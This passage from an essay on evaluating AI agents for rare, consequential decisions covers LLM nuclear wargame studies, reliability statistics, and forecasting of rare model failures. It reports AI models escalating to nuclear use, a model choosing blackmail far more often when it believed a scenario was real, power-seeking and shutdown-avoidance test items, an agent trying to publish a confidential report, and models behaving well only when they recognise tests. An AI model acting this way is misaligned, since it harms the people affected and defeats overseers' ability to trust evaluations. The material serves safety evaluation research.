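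In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced its intended action and then privately chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. In two of those cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action, and the simulation's random accidents turned it into all-out war. No model made a concession, even when it was losing.

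A much larger study found far less nuclear use. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, wrote 151 scenarios and gave eight models several versions of each, asking every question five times. In the scenarios about escalation, every model chose nuclear use in under 2% of its answers, but chose nuclear threats in 8% to 22%.

Part of this gap comes from counting games rather than individual choices. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and two players made a choice each turn. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, about 47% of games would include at least one. The rest of the gap must come from differences in the models, the scenarios or the rules.

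The same model can look cautious or reckless depending on the rules of the test. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) gave nine models a single move in a board game. The model's side had already armed its nuclear weapons, its opponent could not retaliate, and launching guaranteed victory. GPT-5.2 appeared in all three 2026 studies.

| Study | Situation | How often GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons |
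|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Single answers to escalation scenarios | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne | Games with no deadline | 17% of games |
| Payne | Games with a deadline | 100% of games |
| Touchent | One move that guarantees victory | 93–100% of runs |

None of these figures is a good estimate of what GPT-5.2 would advise in a real crisis. Touchent deliberately made launching the winning move and left civilians out of the prompt. In Payne's games, the side that escalated further gained territory, so a model that played to win had a reason to escalate. A model can escalate to win a game without being willing to do so when lives are at stake. Touchent chose the board-game format partly because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike.

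Fixed options can also distort the results. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 19% of answers about escalation. On arms control, they chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and each time proposed cooperating if certain conditions were met. A real adviser could also ask for more information or consult an ally.

Simulations can still reveal some faults without anyone knowing the right answer. In Touchent's study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of English runs and in none of the Japanese runs when its side was already winning. Adding an instruction to write all its analysis in English raised the English figure to 93%. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) earlier found that rewording a prompt without changing its meaning could alter models' recommendations. In a study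 by Jensen and colleagues, all five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24%, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and neither in others.

An AI adviser is unreliable if its recommendation changes with the language used or from one run to the next, regardless of which recommendation is correct. But a consistent adviser may still be wrong. In the benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers about escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

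### Judging the reasoning instead

If outcomes are uninformative, reviewers could judge how the agent reached its decision. Baron and Hershey's argument supports this, since information that arrives after a decision cannot have made it better or worse. The PocketOS agent's unchecked guess would have been a poor decision even if the volume had served only staging, and a reviewer could have said so before anyone knew the result. Reviewers can also check routine work this way, so developers can collect many examples of such checks.

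CeSIA says that checking a solution is often easier than producing one, but that checking becomes much harder if the system is trying to deceive the checker. A milder problem is that the reasons an agent writes down may not be the ones that determine its action. Payne found some connection between written reasons and actions. Claude Sonnet 4 described a limit to how far it would escalate and kept to it. But Claude also once wrote that it might be underestimating the risks of escalation, and in the same turn threatened a strategic nuclear strike. A reviewer who graded only the written reasoning might have judged it cautious.

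A model's written reasons can help predict its choice even if they did not cause it. In Touchent's English runs where Claude Sonnet 4.6's side was already winning, the model launched in 1 of the 13 runs where its reasoning used moral language and in 11 of the 17 where it did not. But if developers began rewarding moral language, a model might learn to include it and launch anyway, much as the models trained on rubrics learned to satisfy their graders.

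AI reviewers add errors of their own. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), an AI judge inspected a database and confirmed that an agent had moved all 200 rows correctly. It still marked the work as a failure because a false note from a supposed expert led it to discount that finding. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that earlier scores can also influence an AI judge. In the case where the researchers tested remedies, neither a warning nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the effect. Several AI reviewers that see one another's scores may therefore provide little more evidence than one.

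Debate is another option, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge chooses between them. Each side has a reason to raise facts that the other leaves out, so debate should help most when the relevant facts exist but the judge does not know them. Researchers can score the judge only on questions whose answers they already know, which makes it hard to confirm that debate works for ambiguous decisions. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* raises a similar difficulty about handing strategic decisions to AI systems, which would have to do well on tasks far removed from any that people could check during training and testing.

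Panels of experts can rule out clearly unacceptable choices and show how divided informed opinion is, but they may agree about a problem without agreeing on its solution. Military officers reviewed some of Jensen and colleagues' scenarios and judged all those they reviewed valid, but the researchers did not collect expert answers for comparison. They explained that experts can disagree starkly, so a fair comparison would need a wide range of people. When experts disagree like this, the most accurate label records how they are split, and someone still has to choose which values the agent should follow.

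Unclear authority is often simpler to resolve, because the person responsible can give the agent permission in advance or when it asks. Outside experts cannot give that permission. If the agent asks before an irreversible step, the answer cannot depend on how the step turns out.

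## How can testing measure failures that it almost never sees?

Suppose the firm in the running example has agreed on what counts as a serious mistake, and a new agent then handles 100 rare, consequential decisions without making one. The agent may be excellent, or it may get one such decision in 50 wrong on average and have been lucky. An agent with that failure rate would have about a 13% chance of making no mistakes in 100 decisions. A clean record limits how high the failure rate is likely to be, but it isn't enough to tell which kind of agent the firm has.

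### The rule of three

Let p be the chance of a mistake in any one decision. If the decisions are independent, so that one mistake makes the next neither more nor less likely, the chance of n decisions in a row without a mistake is (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a long clean run becomes. To find the highest rate that still fits the record reasonably well, set this chance to 5%:

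(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if an agent completes n independent trials without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. If the true rate were higher than this, a run of n trials without a failure would occur less than 5% of the time. This is different from a 95% probability that the rate is below 3/n, because that probability also depends on what people had reason to believe about the agent before the trials.

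| Error rate to rule out | Decisions needed, with no mistakes | Time at 100 decisions a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 3.5 months |
| 5% | 59 | 7 months |
| 1% | 299 | 3 years |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 30 years |

The firm's current agents get about 5% of these decisions wrong, and testing would probably reveal a rate that high within seven months. Showing that a new agent gets fewer than 1% wrong would take about 300 decisions, or three years' worth.

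A good agent could easily fail this test. With a true error rate of 0.5%, it would have only a 22% chance of making 300 decisions without a mistake. After one mistake, the limit rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the firm would need about 470 decisions to make the same claim.

### Errors per action and errors per decision

After a year without a serious mistake, the firm could apply the rule to all 1,000,000 of its agents' actions and report an error rate below 0.0003%, or apply it to only the 100 rare consequential decisions and report a rate below 3%. Both figures come from the same evidence, and both are consistent with up to three serious mistakes a year.

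The rate per decision is more useful because it still applies when the mix of work changes. Suppose the firm gave its agents 1,000 consequential decisions a year instead of 100, while the total number of actions stayed the same. Using the rate per action, the firm would still expect at most three mistakes, but the evidence would be consistent with about 30.

In a short test, the rate per action can be almost meaningless. If the firm checked 10,000 random actions and found no serious mistakes, the limit would be 0.03%. Over a year's actions, that would still allow 300 serious mistakes, three times the number of consequential decisions the agents face. Even an agent that got every one of those decisions wrong would have a 37% chance of passing, because the sample might not include any of them.

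Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, describe a similar choice in safety engineering. They suggest measuring how likely a nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown system is to fail each time it is needed. The system is idle most of the time, so it could have a low failure rate per hour and still be likely to fail in an emergency.

### What software engineers found

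In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also published in 1993, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test software on which lives depend. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission would run for an average of about 1.1 million years between failures. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of about 114 years to see one failure, and a single failure would give a very poor estimate of the rate.

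Testers usually fix faults as they find them, so the two NASA researchers asked whether they could extrapolate from the improvement after each repair. In one program, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the one-in-a-billion standard, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

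Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because faults that cause frequent failures appear first, leaving faults that are harder to find and less valuable to fix. In a command and control system they examined, the total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio had risen to 70. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and they argue that only another long run without failure could show that it had not. Retraining changes an AI model much more broadly than a typical repair changes software, so an old model's clean record is weaker evidence about its replacement.

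They also calculated what a clean run implies about the future. If an observer starts with no view about a system and then watches it run for a time t₀ without failure, the chance that it will run for a further time t without failure is

t₀/(t₀ + t)

This probability is one half when t equals t₀. If we count decisions instead of hours, 100 decisions without a mistake would give the firm only even odds of making the next 100 without one.

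Prior evidence can improve those odds, but a developer's record is usually short. If all n of a developer's earlier systems met the required standard, the next one has a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of meeting it, according to Littlewood and Strigini's formula. Ten successes would therefore justify about 92% confidence, and only if the new system resembles the old ones.

Butler and Finelli's calculation is more encouraging for systems that make few decisions. A flight computer that handles ten inputs a second has 360,000 chances to fail during a ten-hour mission. A system that receives one input a month would need far fewer tests to meet the same standard over the same period. If each test took a tenth of a second, testing would take 16 days instead of 1.1 million years.

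The firm faces 100 rare, consequential decisions a year, so if it would accept one serious mistake in ten years, its agents could get one in 1,000 wrong. By the same arithmetic, about 3,000 simulated decisions without a mistake would support the claim that the agents stay within that limit, and computers could run them fairly quickly. But Butler and Finelli point out that testers also have to check whether each answer is right, which can take longer than producing it. If a reviewer spent an hour on each decision, 3,000 of them would take about a year and a half of full-time work. The firm would also need 3,000 realistic cases, which is 30 years' worth at its current rate.

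*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) found that faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, and that other doubts then mattered more, particularly whether the simulation and the program that checks the answers can be trusted. If overseers think there is a 10% chance that the checking program cannot recognise a certain kind of mistake, its clean results do nothing to rule that out, however many it reports.

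### What driverless cars show

Rare failures are hard to measure even for cars, which produce far more data than rare consequential decisions do, and where it is usually clear whether someone has died in a crash. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND, 2016) calculated how much driving it would take to show that autonomous cars are safe. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were at least as safe. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

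Estimating a failure rate takes much more data than ruling out a high one. To measure a rate to within 20% with 95% confidence, testers need to see about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 failures. For cars with the same fatality rate as the average human driver, this would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. The firm's agents make five serious mistakes a year, so measuring their error rate this precisely would take about 19 years. Kalra and Paddock note that a system's failure rate becomes harder to measure as the system improves.

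Driverless taxis have since covered a large part of the first distance. Waymo's cars had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by December 2025, and Quartz (2026) reported more than 220 million by March. That is plenty for studying common outcomes. In the data up to December, the cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from an American road safety institute, found 81% fewer over about 50 million miles.

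Even so, Waymo said it did not yet have enough miles to draw statistical conclusions about deaths alone. It groups deaths with serious injuries, which are more common, and reports 92% fewer crashes in the combined category. Grouping them also avoids a misleading result, because if only serious injuries were counted, a change that turned some of them into deaths would make the cars look safer.

In a single city, even serious-injury and fatal crashes combined can be too rare to show whether self-driving cars are safer than human drivers. Waymo (2026) estimated that a typical driver would have had about 1.2 such crashes over the 5.4 million miles its cars drove in Atlanta. If the cars were only as safe as that driver, they would still have about a 30% chance of having no such crashes over that distance.

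The firm could similarly look for smaller mistakes that might predict serious ones, such as agents requesting more access than they need. These are common enough to measure, but the firm would have to establish that they predict serious mistakes. It could also test agents on reconstructions of past accidents. When Waymo simulated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Such tests don't measure how often a system causes new accidents.

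Waymo also combines results from successive versions of its software, because dividing the miles between versions would leave too few for each. It relies on a separate process to decide whether a new version is safe to release. A company that replaces its AI model every few months would also have to choose between combining results across versions and having too little data on each, and it would have much less data than Waymo.

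### Forecasting from a small test

Most tests record only whether a model failed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes a way to learn more from questions that the model appears to handle safely.

Testers can begin with a query's elicitation probability, the chance that a response to that query will show a particular behaviour. If a model refuses a request for dangerous instructions 9,999 times out of 10,000 and complies once, the elicitation probability of compliance is 0.01%, and a single attempt would almost certainly look safe. Most queries have very low probabilities, but a few have much higher ones, so a deployment with more queries than the test will probably include some that are riskier than any tested.

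The method first converts each elicitation probability, p, into a score:

score = −log(−log p)

With natural logarithms, a probability of one in a million scores about −2.6, 1% scores −1.5, and 50% scores 0.4. A higher score means a riskier query, and the scale spreads out very small probabilities that would otherwise all look like zero.

Next, the researchers take the ten highest scores. For each one, they find the share of test queries that score at least as high. In a test with 1,000 queries, this share runs from 1 in 1,000 for the top score to 10 in 1,000 for the tenth. They then fit a straight line:

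log(share) = a × score + b

Here a is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores. To forecast the riskiest query among n, they set the share to 1/n, find the matching score on the line, and convert that score back into a probability.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the riskiest 1% have elicitation probabilities of at least one in a million, and the riskiest 0.1% at least one in 10,000. On the straight line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p by the same factor, here two-thirds.

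| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the riskiest query | How obtained |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | Test |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | Test |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | Forecast |

A tester who tried each of the 1,000 queries once would probably see no failures. But the forecast suggests that a deployment with a million queries would include a query that produced the behaviour about once in every 15 attempts.

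The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three patterns, one of which, the Gumbel distribution, produces a straight line when plotted this way. Jones and colleagues assumed that elicitation scores follow this pattern and checked how well the resulting forecasts worked.

The researchers' main tests concerned misuse. An AI model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, designed to obtain information about that substance. The researchers measured how likely several Claude models were to give a specific harmful answer. They made forecasts from small sets of queries and compared them with the results for much larger sets.

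When 900 queries were used to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across a wider range of tests, 72% of the forecasts of worst-query risk, which is the highest probability that any one query in the larger set elicits the behavior, were that close. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been very far off.

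The researchers compared their straight-line method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of concentrating on the highest. The baseline's estimates were off by an average factor of about 250. It underestimated the worst-query risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line method. Underestimates matter because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

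A second experiment was closer to the decisions an agent makes. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that set up a model for a particular job. Under these prompts, they asked the same model multiple-choice questions in which some answers would increase its power or prevent people from shutting it down. On average, forecasts of the highest chance of a bad answer were off by 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the baseline. When no prompt in the small test had made the bad answer more likely than the good one, the errors were 14 and 18 points. The advantage was smaller in these cases, where a developer most needs a forecast.

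The risk from a deployment can be high even when every query looks fairly safe. If 100,000 queries each have a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful response, the chance of at least one harmful response is about 63%. Jones and colleagues call this chance the aggregate risk. They forecast it by combining the measured probabilities with an estimate of the tail, the unlikely, extreme end of the range.

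The firm could use this method to learn more from its few real cases. It might reconstruct 100 past decisions and run a new agent 1,000 times on each. Repeated runs could reveal a disastrous action that the agent chose in only three of the 1,000 runs on one case, which a single run would probably miss. But the straight line would depend on only ten of the 100 decisions, and replacing one or two of them could change the forecast considerably. The largest deployments that Jones and colleagues simulated were also only about 1,000 times the size of the test.

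### Searching for failures on purpose

Forecasting from random queries still wastes most of the testing effort on safe ones. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared ways to concentrate that effort. Each method estimated the chance that random text would make a small language model choose a particular next token. The true chances ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. Wu and Hilton measured them by running each model about 4 billion times, but allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 runs.

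The most successful methods used importance sampling, which makes the rare outcome more common during testing and then corrects for the change. For example, the firm could build a test in which half the actions were rare consequential decisions, instead of one in 10,000. These decisions would be 5,000 times as common as in real use, so each mistake in them would count as 1/5,000 of a mistake. If the agent made five mistakes in 1,000 test actions, all in consequential decisions, its estimated rate in real use would be one mistake per million actions. This correction works only if testers know how common each type of case is in real use, which is difficult to know for invented dilemmas.

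Importance sampling also has to find some failures, so Wu and Hilton tested a second approach that doesn't. It used patterns in a model's internal calculations to estimate the chance of an output. It did better than random sampling but worse than importance sampling. They remain interested in it because it could work when examples are too hard to find. But both approaches predicted only a single token, whereas a harmful decision by an agent may take many steps.

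Researchers have deliberately searched for failures in other kinds of AI for years. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato and colleagues tested agents on simulated driving and on controlling a humanoid body. The trained agents failed too rarely to show which situations were dangerous, so the researchers used weaker versions of the same agents to identify them. They then focused their tests on those situations and found failures much faster than random testing did.

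Language models can now do much of the searching for failures. In 2025, Anthropic released Petri, an auditing tool in which one model plays the user and simulates the tools available to the model under test. Another model reads the conversations and scores them for signs of bad behaviour. In their 2026 search, Lynch and colleagues found that newer models could still fail in unfamiliar high-stakes situations.

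Finding a failure proves that it is possible, but does not show how often it happens. Jones and colleagues warn that a search may find behaviour too rare to matter in practice. It may also miss a common failure by testing the wrong cases. The rule of three cannot correct for this, because a deliberate search does not sample real cases at random. An auditor could fail ten thousand times to make an agent misbehave because every attempt used the same ineffective idea.

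One way to judge an auditor is to train faults into some models on purpose and see how many it finds. Suppose it finds 60% of them, and overseers initially think there is a 20% chance that a new model has a serious fault. If the auditor finds nothing, the chance falls to

(0.20 × 0.40)/(0.20 × 0.40 + 0.80) ≈ 9%

This is useful evidence, but relying on it means assuming that natural faults are as easy to find as planted ones and that the auditor raises no false alarms about sound models.

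Forecasts can help testers decide where to search. Jones and colleagues considered a tester with a fixed budget who could generate many queries with a cheap model or fewer with a better one. Their forecasts correctly predicted the more effective option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the option that was more often better. The forecasts' accuracy rose to 79% when one option was more than 100 times as effective as the other.

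### Where the calculations stop applying

The rule of three and the forecasting method both assume that test cases resemble the ones a system will meet in use. A difference between the two, known as distribution shift, can make a good result misleading. Suppose an agent gets 0.1% of familiar decisions wrong and 20% of unfamiliar ones. If unfamiliar decisions make up 1% of the test, its measured error rate will be about 0.3%. If they make up 10% of real decisions, its error rate in use will be about 2.1%, seven times as high. More tests with the same mix would measure the 0.3% more precisely without revealing the higher rate.

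Littlewood and Strigini observed that the same operating system could be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to predict how reliable it would be in a new environment. Jones and colleagues suggest collecting test queries from past use or a small trial release. This approach would work better for routine requests than for rare ones, which a small trial might not include. People who want to misuse a model can also change their methods after its release.

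Failures can also be correlated, so that one makes others more likely. Suppose the firm tests an agent on 300 cases, made by writing ten versions of each of 30 scenarios. If the agent misunderstands one scenario, it may fail all ten versions. A standard formula for the number of independent cases in such a sample is

n/(1 + (m − 1)r)

Here m is the number of versions of each scenario and r is the correlation between their results. If n is 300, m is 10 and r is 0.5, the effective sample size is about 55. A test with no failures would then support an error rate below about 5.5%, rather than below 1%.

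The same problem affects backup systems. If two systems each failed once in 1,000 cases and their failures were independent, they would fail together only once in a million. Littlewood and Strigini found it unjustified to assume independence even when different teams write the two programs, because both tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Copies of one AI model have even more in common, so a copy that checks another may repeat its mistake.

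A shared fault can stay hidden through millions of flights. In 2020, as China Airlines flight CI202 landed in Taipei, all three of its primary flight control computers failed almost simultaneously. The crew lost the automatic brakes, thrust reversers and ground spoilers, and stopped the plane about 30 feet before the end of the runway. The software had supported more than 8.7 million flights without another known failure of this kind. By the rule of three, even that record could rule out only failure rates above about one in 2.9 million flights.

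Testers also have to name a behaviour before they can measure how often it happens. Testers with evidence that an agent never deletes live data still know little about whether it might publish a confidential report, as one of Anthropic's agents tried to do. Jones and colleagues mostly looked for a known harmful answer, which a computer could recognise. In a more realistic experiment, they collected at least a million responses, 100 or more for each of 10,000 queries. That was far too many for people to read, so a program checked for a keyword.

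When the right answer is unclear, a keyword search can't distinguish a good decision from a bad one. An AI grader could judge such cases, but its mistakes would weaken the result. If it missed half of an agent's errors, finding none in n decisions would support an upper limit of about 6/n on the agent's error rate, instead of 3/n.

Finally, a model may recognise that it is in a test and behave differently. Wu and Hilton discuss the possibility that a model looks for signs of testing and behaves well only when it finds them. Anthropic's original blackmail experiments in 2025 provide some evidence that recognition matters. Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was a test. This does not prove that the belief caused the difference, since a model's written reasoning may not reveal why it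 acted.

Testing can miss a high failure rate even if an agent recognises only some of the tests. Suppose an agent gets 5% of real decisions wrong, but recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those. Its measured error rate would be only 0.5%, and it would have a 22% chance of completing 300 tests without a mistake. If it recognised none of the tests, that chance would be about one in five million. Testers who don't know which tests the agent recognised can't tell how many of its good results reflect how it would behave in real decisions.

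Wu and Hilton suggest testing a model on a range of inputs wide enough to include anything it might meet in use, then estimating the chance of a catastrophic response. Testers would need a very strict definition of catastrophe to keep unusual inputs from triggering false alarms. They could also replay recorded requests from real users, which should be harder to distinguish from normal work. Jones and colleagues also propose measuring elicitation probabilities during deployment, so developers could see whether a model was getting closer to a dangerous response. The firm could do this for its rare consequential decisions too, but it would receive only about two new cases a week.

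## How reliable are forecasts of unlikely, severe outcomes?

A firm that wants a new agent to make its rare, high-stakes decisions usually can't wait three years for 300 clean results. It has to forecast the chance of a serious mistake, even if only informally, from test results, experience with older models and expert opinion, then decide whether that chance is acceptable.

Small differences in the forecast can change whether a firm should delegate a decision to an agent. Suppose that delegating one decision saves the firm $3,000 and that a serious mistake costs $1 million. If the agent gets 0.1% of these decisions wrong, mistakes cost an average of $1,000 per decision, so delegating is worthwhile. At 1%, the average cost is $10,000, which is more than the firm saves. The firm therefore needs a forecaster who can tell 0.1% from 1%, and an ordinary track record is weak evidence of that ability.

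### Scoring small probabilities

A scoring rule turns a forecast and its outcome into a number. The rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they really believe. The best known is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where 1 means the event happened and 0 means it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the true probability is p and the forecaster says q, the expected score is

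p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

If an event has probability p and the forecast is q, the expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², where lower is better. Even a perfect forecaster has an expected score of p(1 − p). The second term is the penalty for error, which is zero only when q equals p. If an event has a probability of 0.1%, a forecast of 1% adds 0.009², or 0.000081, to the expected score.

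The log score is also proper. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, and the expected penalty for error is

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

| True probability | Forecast | Brier penalty | Log penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60% | 0.01 | 0.022 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.000081 | 0.0067 |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.00000081 | 0.0014 |

The Brier score penalises saying 60% instead of 70% on an ordinary question about as much as 123 tenfold overestimates of a one-in-1,000 event, so a forecaster who is good at elections and interest rates could top a ranking while being badly wrong about disasters. The log score reduces that ratio to about three. Both rules also penalise a tenfold underestimate less than a tenfold overestimate, although the underestimate would lead the firm to delegate a decision it should have kept.

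We can also use the log penalty to calculate how many resolved questions it takes to tell two forecasters apart, with the same arithmetic as for the good and poor policies. If the true probability is 0.1%, it takes about 3.0/0.0067, or 450, questions to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the forecaster who said 0.1% over the one who said 1%, which is four and a half years of the firm's own decisions. Telling 0.1% from 0.01% would take about 2,100 questions, or 21 years.

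Nearly all of this evidence comes from questions where the disaster did not happen. Each of these shifts the odds towards the lower forecast by about 0.9%, while one disaster shifts them tenfold towards the higher forecast and cancels out about 250 questions without one.

Forecasters can build a record faster by answering questions about many different rare events. Researchers can then check their calibration, which is how closely their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. But a forecaster might give 300 events a 1% chance each when such events really happen 2% of the time. There would still be a 15% chance that three or fewer occur, which would make the forecaster look well calibrated or even too pessimistic. Forecasters who are well calibrated on coups and bankruptcies also may not be well calibrated on failures by AI agents.

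### When losses have no typical size

The firm assumed in its calculation that every serious mistake costs $1 million. Real losses vary, and a few may be far larger than the rest. A distribution has a fat tail when such extreme values are common enough to account for much of the average.

A simple example is the Pareto distribution. Above some threshold K, the chance that a loss exceeds x is (K/x)^α, and a smaller α means a fatter tail. When α is greater than 1, the average loss above the threshold is

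αK/(α − 1)

Suppose three forecasters all give a 1% chance that a decision will cost the firm more than $1 million, but disagree about α.

| α | Average loss, if above $1 million | Contribution to expected loss | Average if losses cannot exceed $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $1.5 million | $15,000 | $1.5 million |
| 1.5 | $3 million | $30,000 | $2.4 million |
| 1.1 | $11 million | $110,000 | $3.1 million |

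All three get the same score on whether the loss will exceed $1 million, however many times the question is asked, yet their estimates of the expected loss differ by a factor of seven. Past losses may not show which estimate is right either. When α is 1.1, about 93% of losses above the threshold are smaller than the average, so a firm that has seen only a few will probably underestimate the average. When α is 1 or less, the average is infinite.

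Nassim Taleb, Yaneer Bar-Yam and Pasquale Cirillo made this objection in *On single point forecasts for fat-tailed variables* (2022), which grew out of a dispute over forecasts of COVID-19 deaths. They argued that a single number gives very little information about a fat-tailed quantity, and that people managing such risks should study the tail and limit their exposure to it. They also criticised forecasting tournaments, where people mostly answer yes-or-no questions.

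The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research made such tournaments prominent, replied with Yunzi Lu and Barbara Mellers in *False dichotomy alert* (2023). They said the tournaments were meant to help intelligence analysts judge probabilities, which required questions that resolved quickly, and were never meant to measure the tails of disasters. They also asked how Taleb and his co-authors could justify accepting so many false alarms without an unstated estimate of how likely disaster was. But they conceded that it was unclear how much their own methods improved judgments of rare, high-impact events.

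Tetlock's question applies to any firm that refuses to delegate. If delegation saves $3,000 and a mistake costs $1 million, refusing makes financial sense only if the chance of a mistake is above 0.3%. Taleb's objection is that the $1 million may be the least reliable number in the calculation. The firm can partly avoid this dispute by limiting what an agent can destroy or spend, for example with separate backups and narrow permissions. In the table, a $10 million limit reduces the gap between the highest and lowest estimates from sevenfold to about twofold, which makes an estimate of how often mistakes happen much more useful.

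### A tournament about human extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, asked about the risk of human extinction in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were either experts in fields relevant to such risks or superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages. Participants worked alone, then in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally considered another team's arguments. The tournament rewarded accurate forecasts and explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

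The organisers could not wait until 2100 to score the long-run answers, so they rewarded participants for predicting what others in the tournament would say. This encourages careful thought but can't show whether a whole group is wrong.

*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the median forecasts for a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, where a catastrophe means the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

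| Outcome by 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction | 6% | 1% |

The groups disagreed most about AI. The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that it would cause human extinction by 2100, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) reports that the participants exchanged millions of words but their beliefs barely converged. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people may have looked for arguments that confirmed their views because they did not expect embarrassing feedback on such distant questions.

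Waiting until 2100 might not settle which forecast of extinction was better. If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to compare them. If humanity survives, the odds will shift towards the superforecasters' forecast by a factor of only about 1.05, because it implied a 99% chance of survival and the other implied 94%. Someone who began by considering the two forecasts equally credible would then think the superforecasters' had a 51% chance of being the better one.

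The institute later brought together people concerned about AI risk and people sceptical of it to look for earlier events that might change their minds. The two groups were about 20 percentage points apart on the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The best short-run question was whether independent evaluators would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown, and the groups expected the answer to narrow the gap by about one point. Much of the disagreement was about timing. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would have severe effects on humanity, such as a major fall in population, within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%.

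By 2025, many of the tournament's short-run questions had resolved. The institute found that experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall, and that both had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025, a result that favours the experts by almost four to one on this question. But someone who correctly predicts how fast AI will improve may still misjudge whether it will cause a catastrophe.

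### AI forecasters

AI models can answer thousands of forecasting questions cheaply, so they can build long records much faster than people. ForecastBench, a benchmark from the same institute, tests them on events that have not yet happened, so the answers can't have been in their training data. In October 2025, the institute reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for superforecasters, after adjusting for question difficulty. It projected that models would match superforecasters around November 2026.

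The gap of 0.02 was about 250 times the expected penalty for giving a 1% chance to an event whose true probability is 0.1%. A model could therefore match the superforecasters' overall score while overestimating every one-in-1,000 risk tenfold, or underestimating it by an even larger factor.

Halawi, Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 that their AI forecasting system did worse than human crowds on questions where the crowd was nearly certain, probably because the system rarely gave very low probabilities. This hedging does little harm on most questions. For the firm, though, a forecast of 2% when the true risk was 0.1% would make a worthwhile delegation look like a loss of $17,000 per decision. Developers can correct consistent hedging by adjusting the forecasts, but they need many resolved questions in the same low range to learn the right adjustment.

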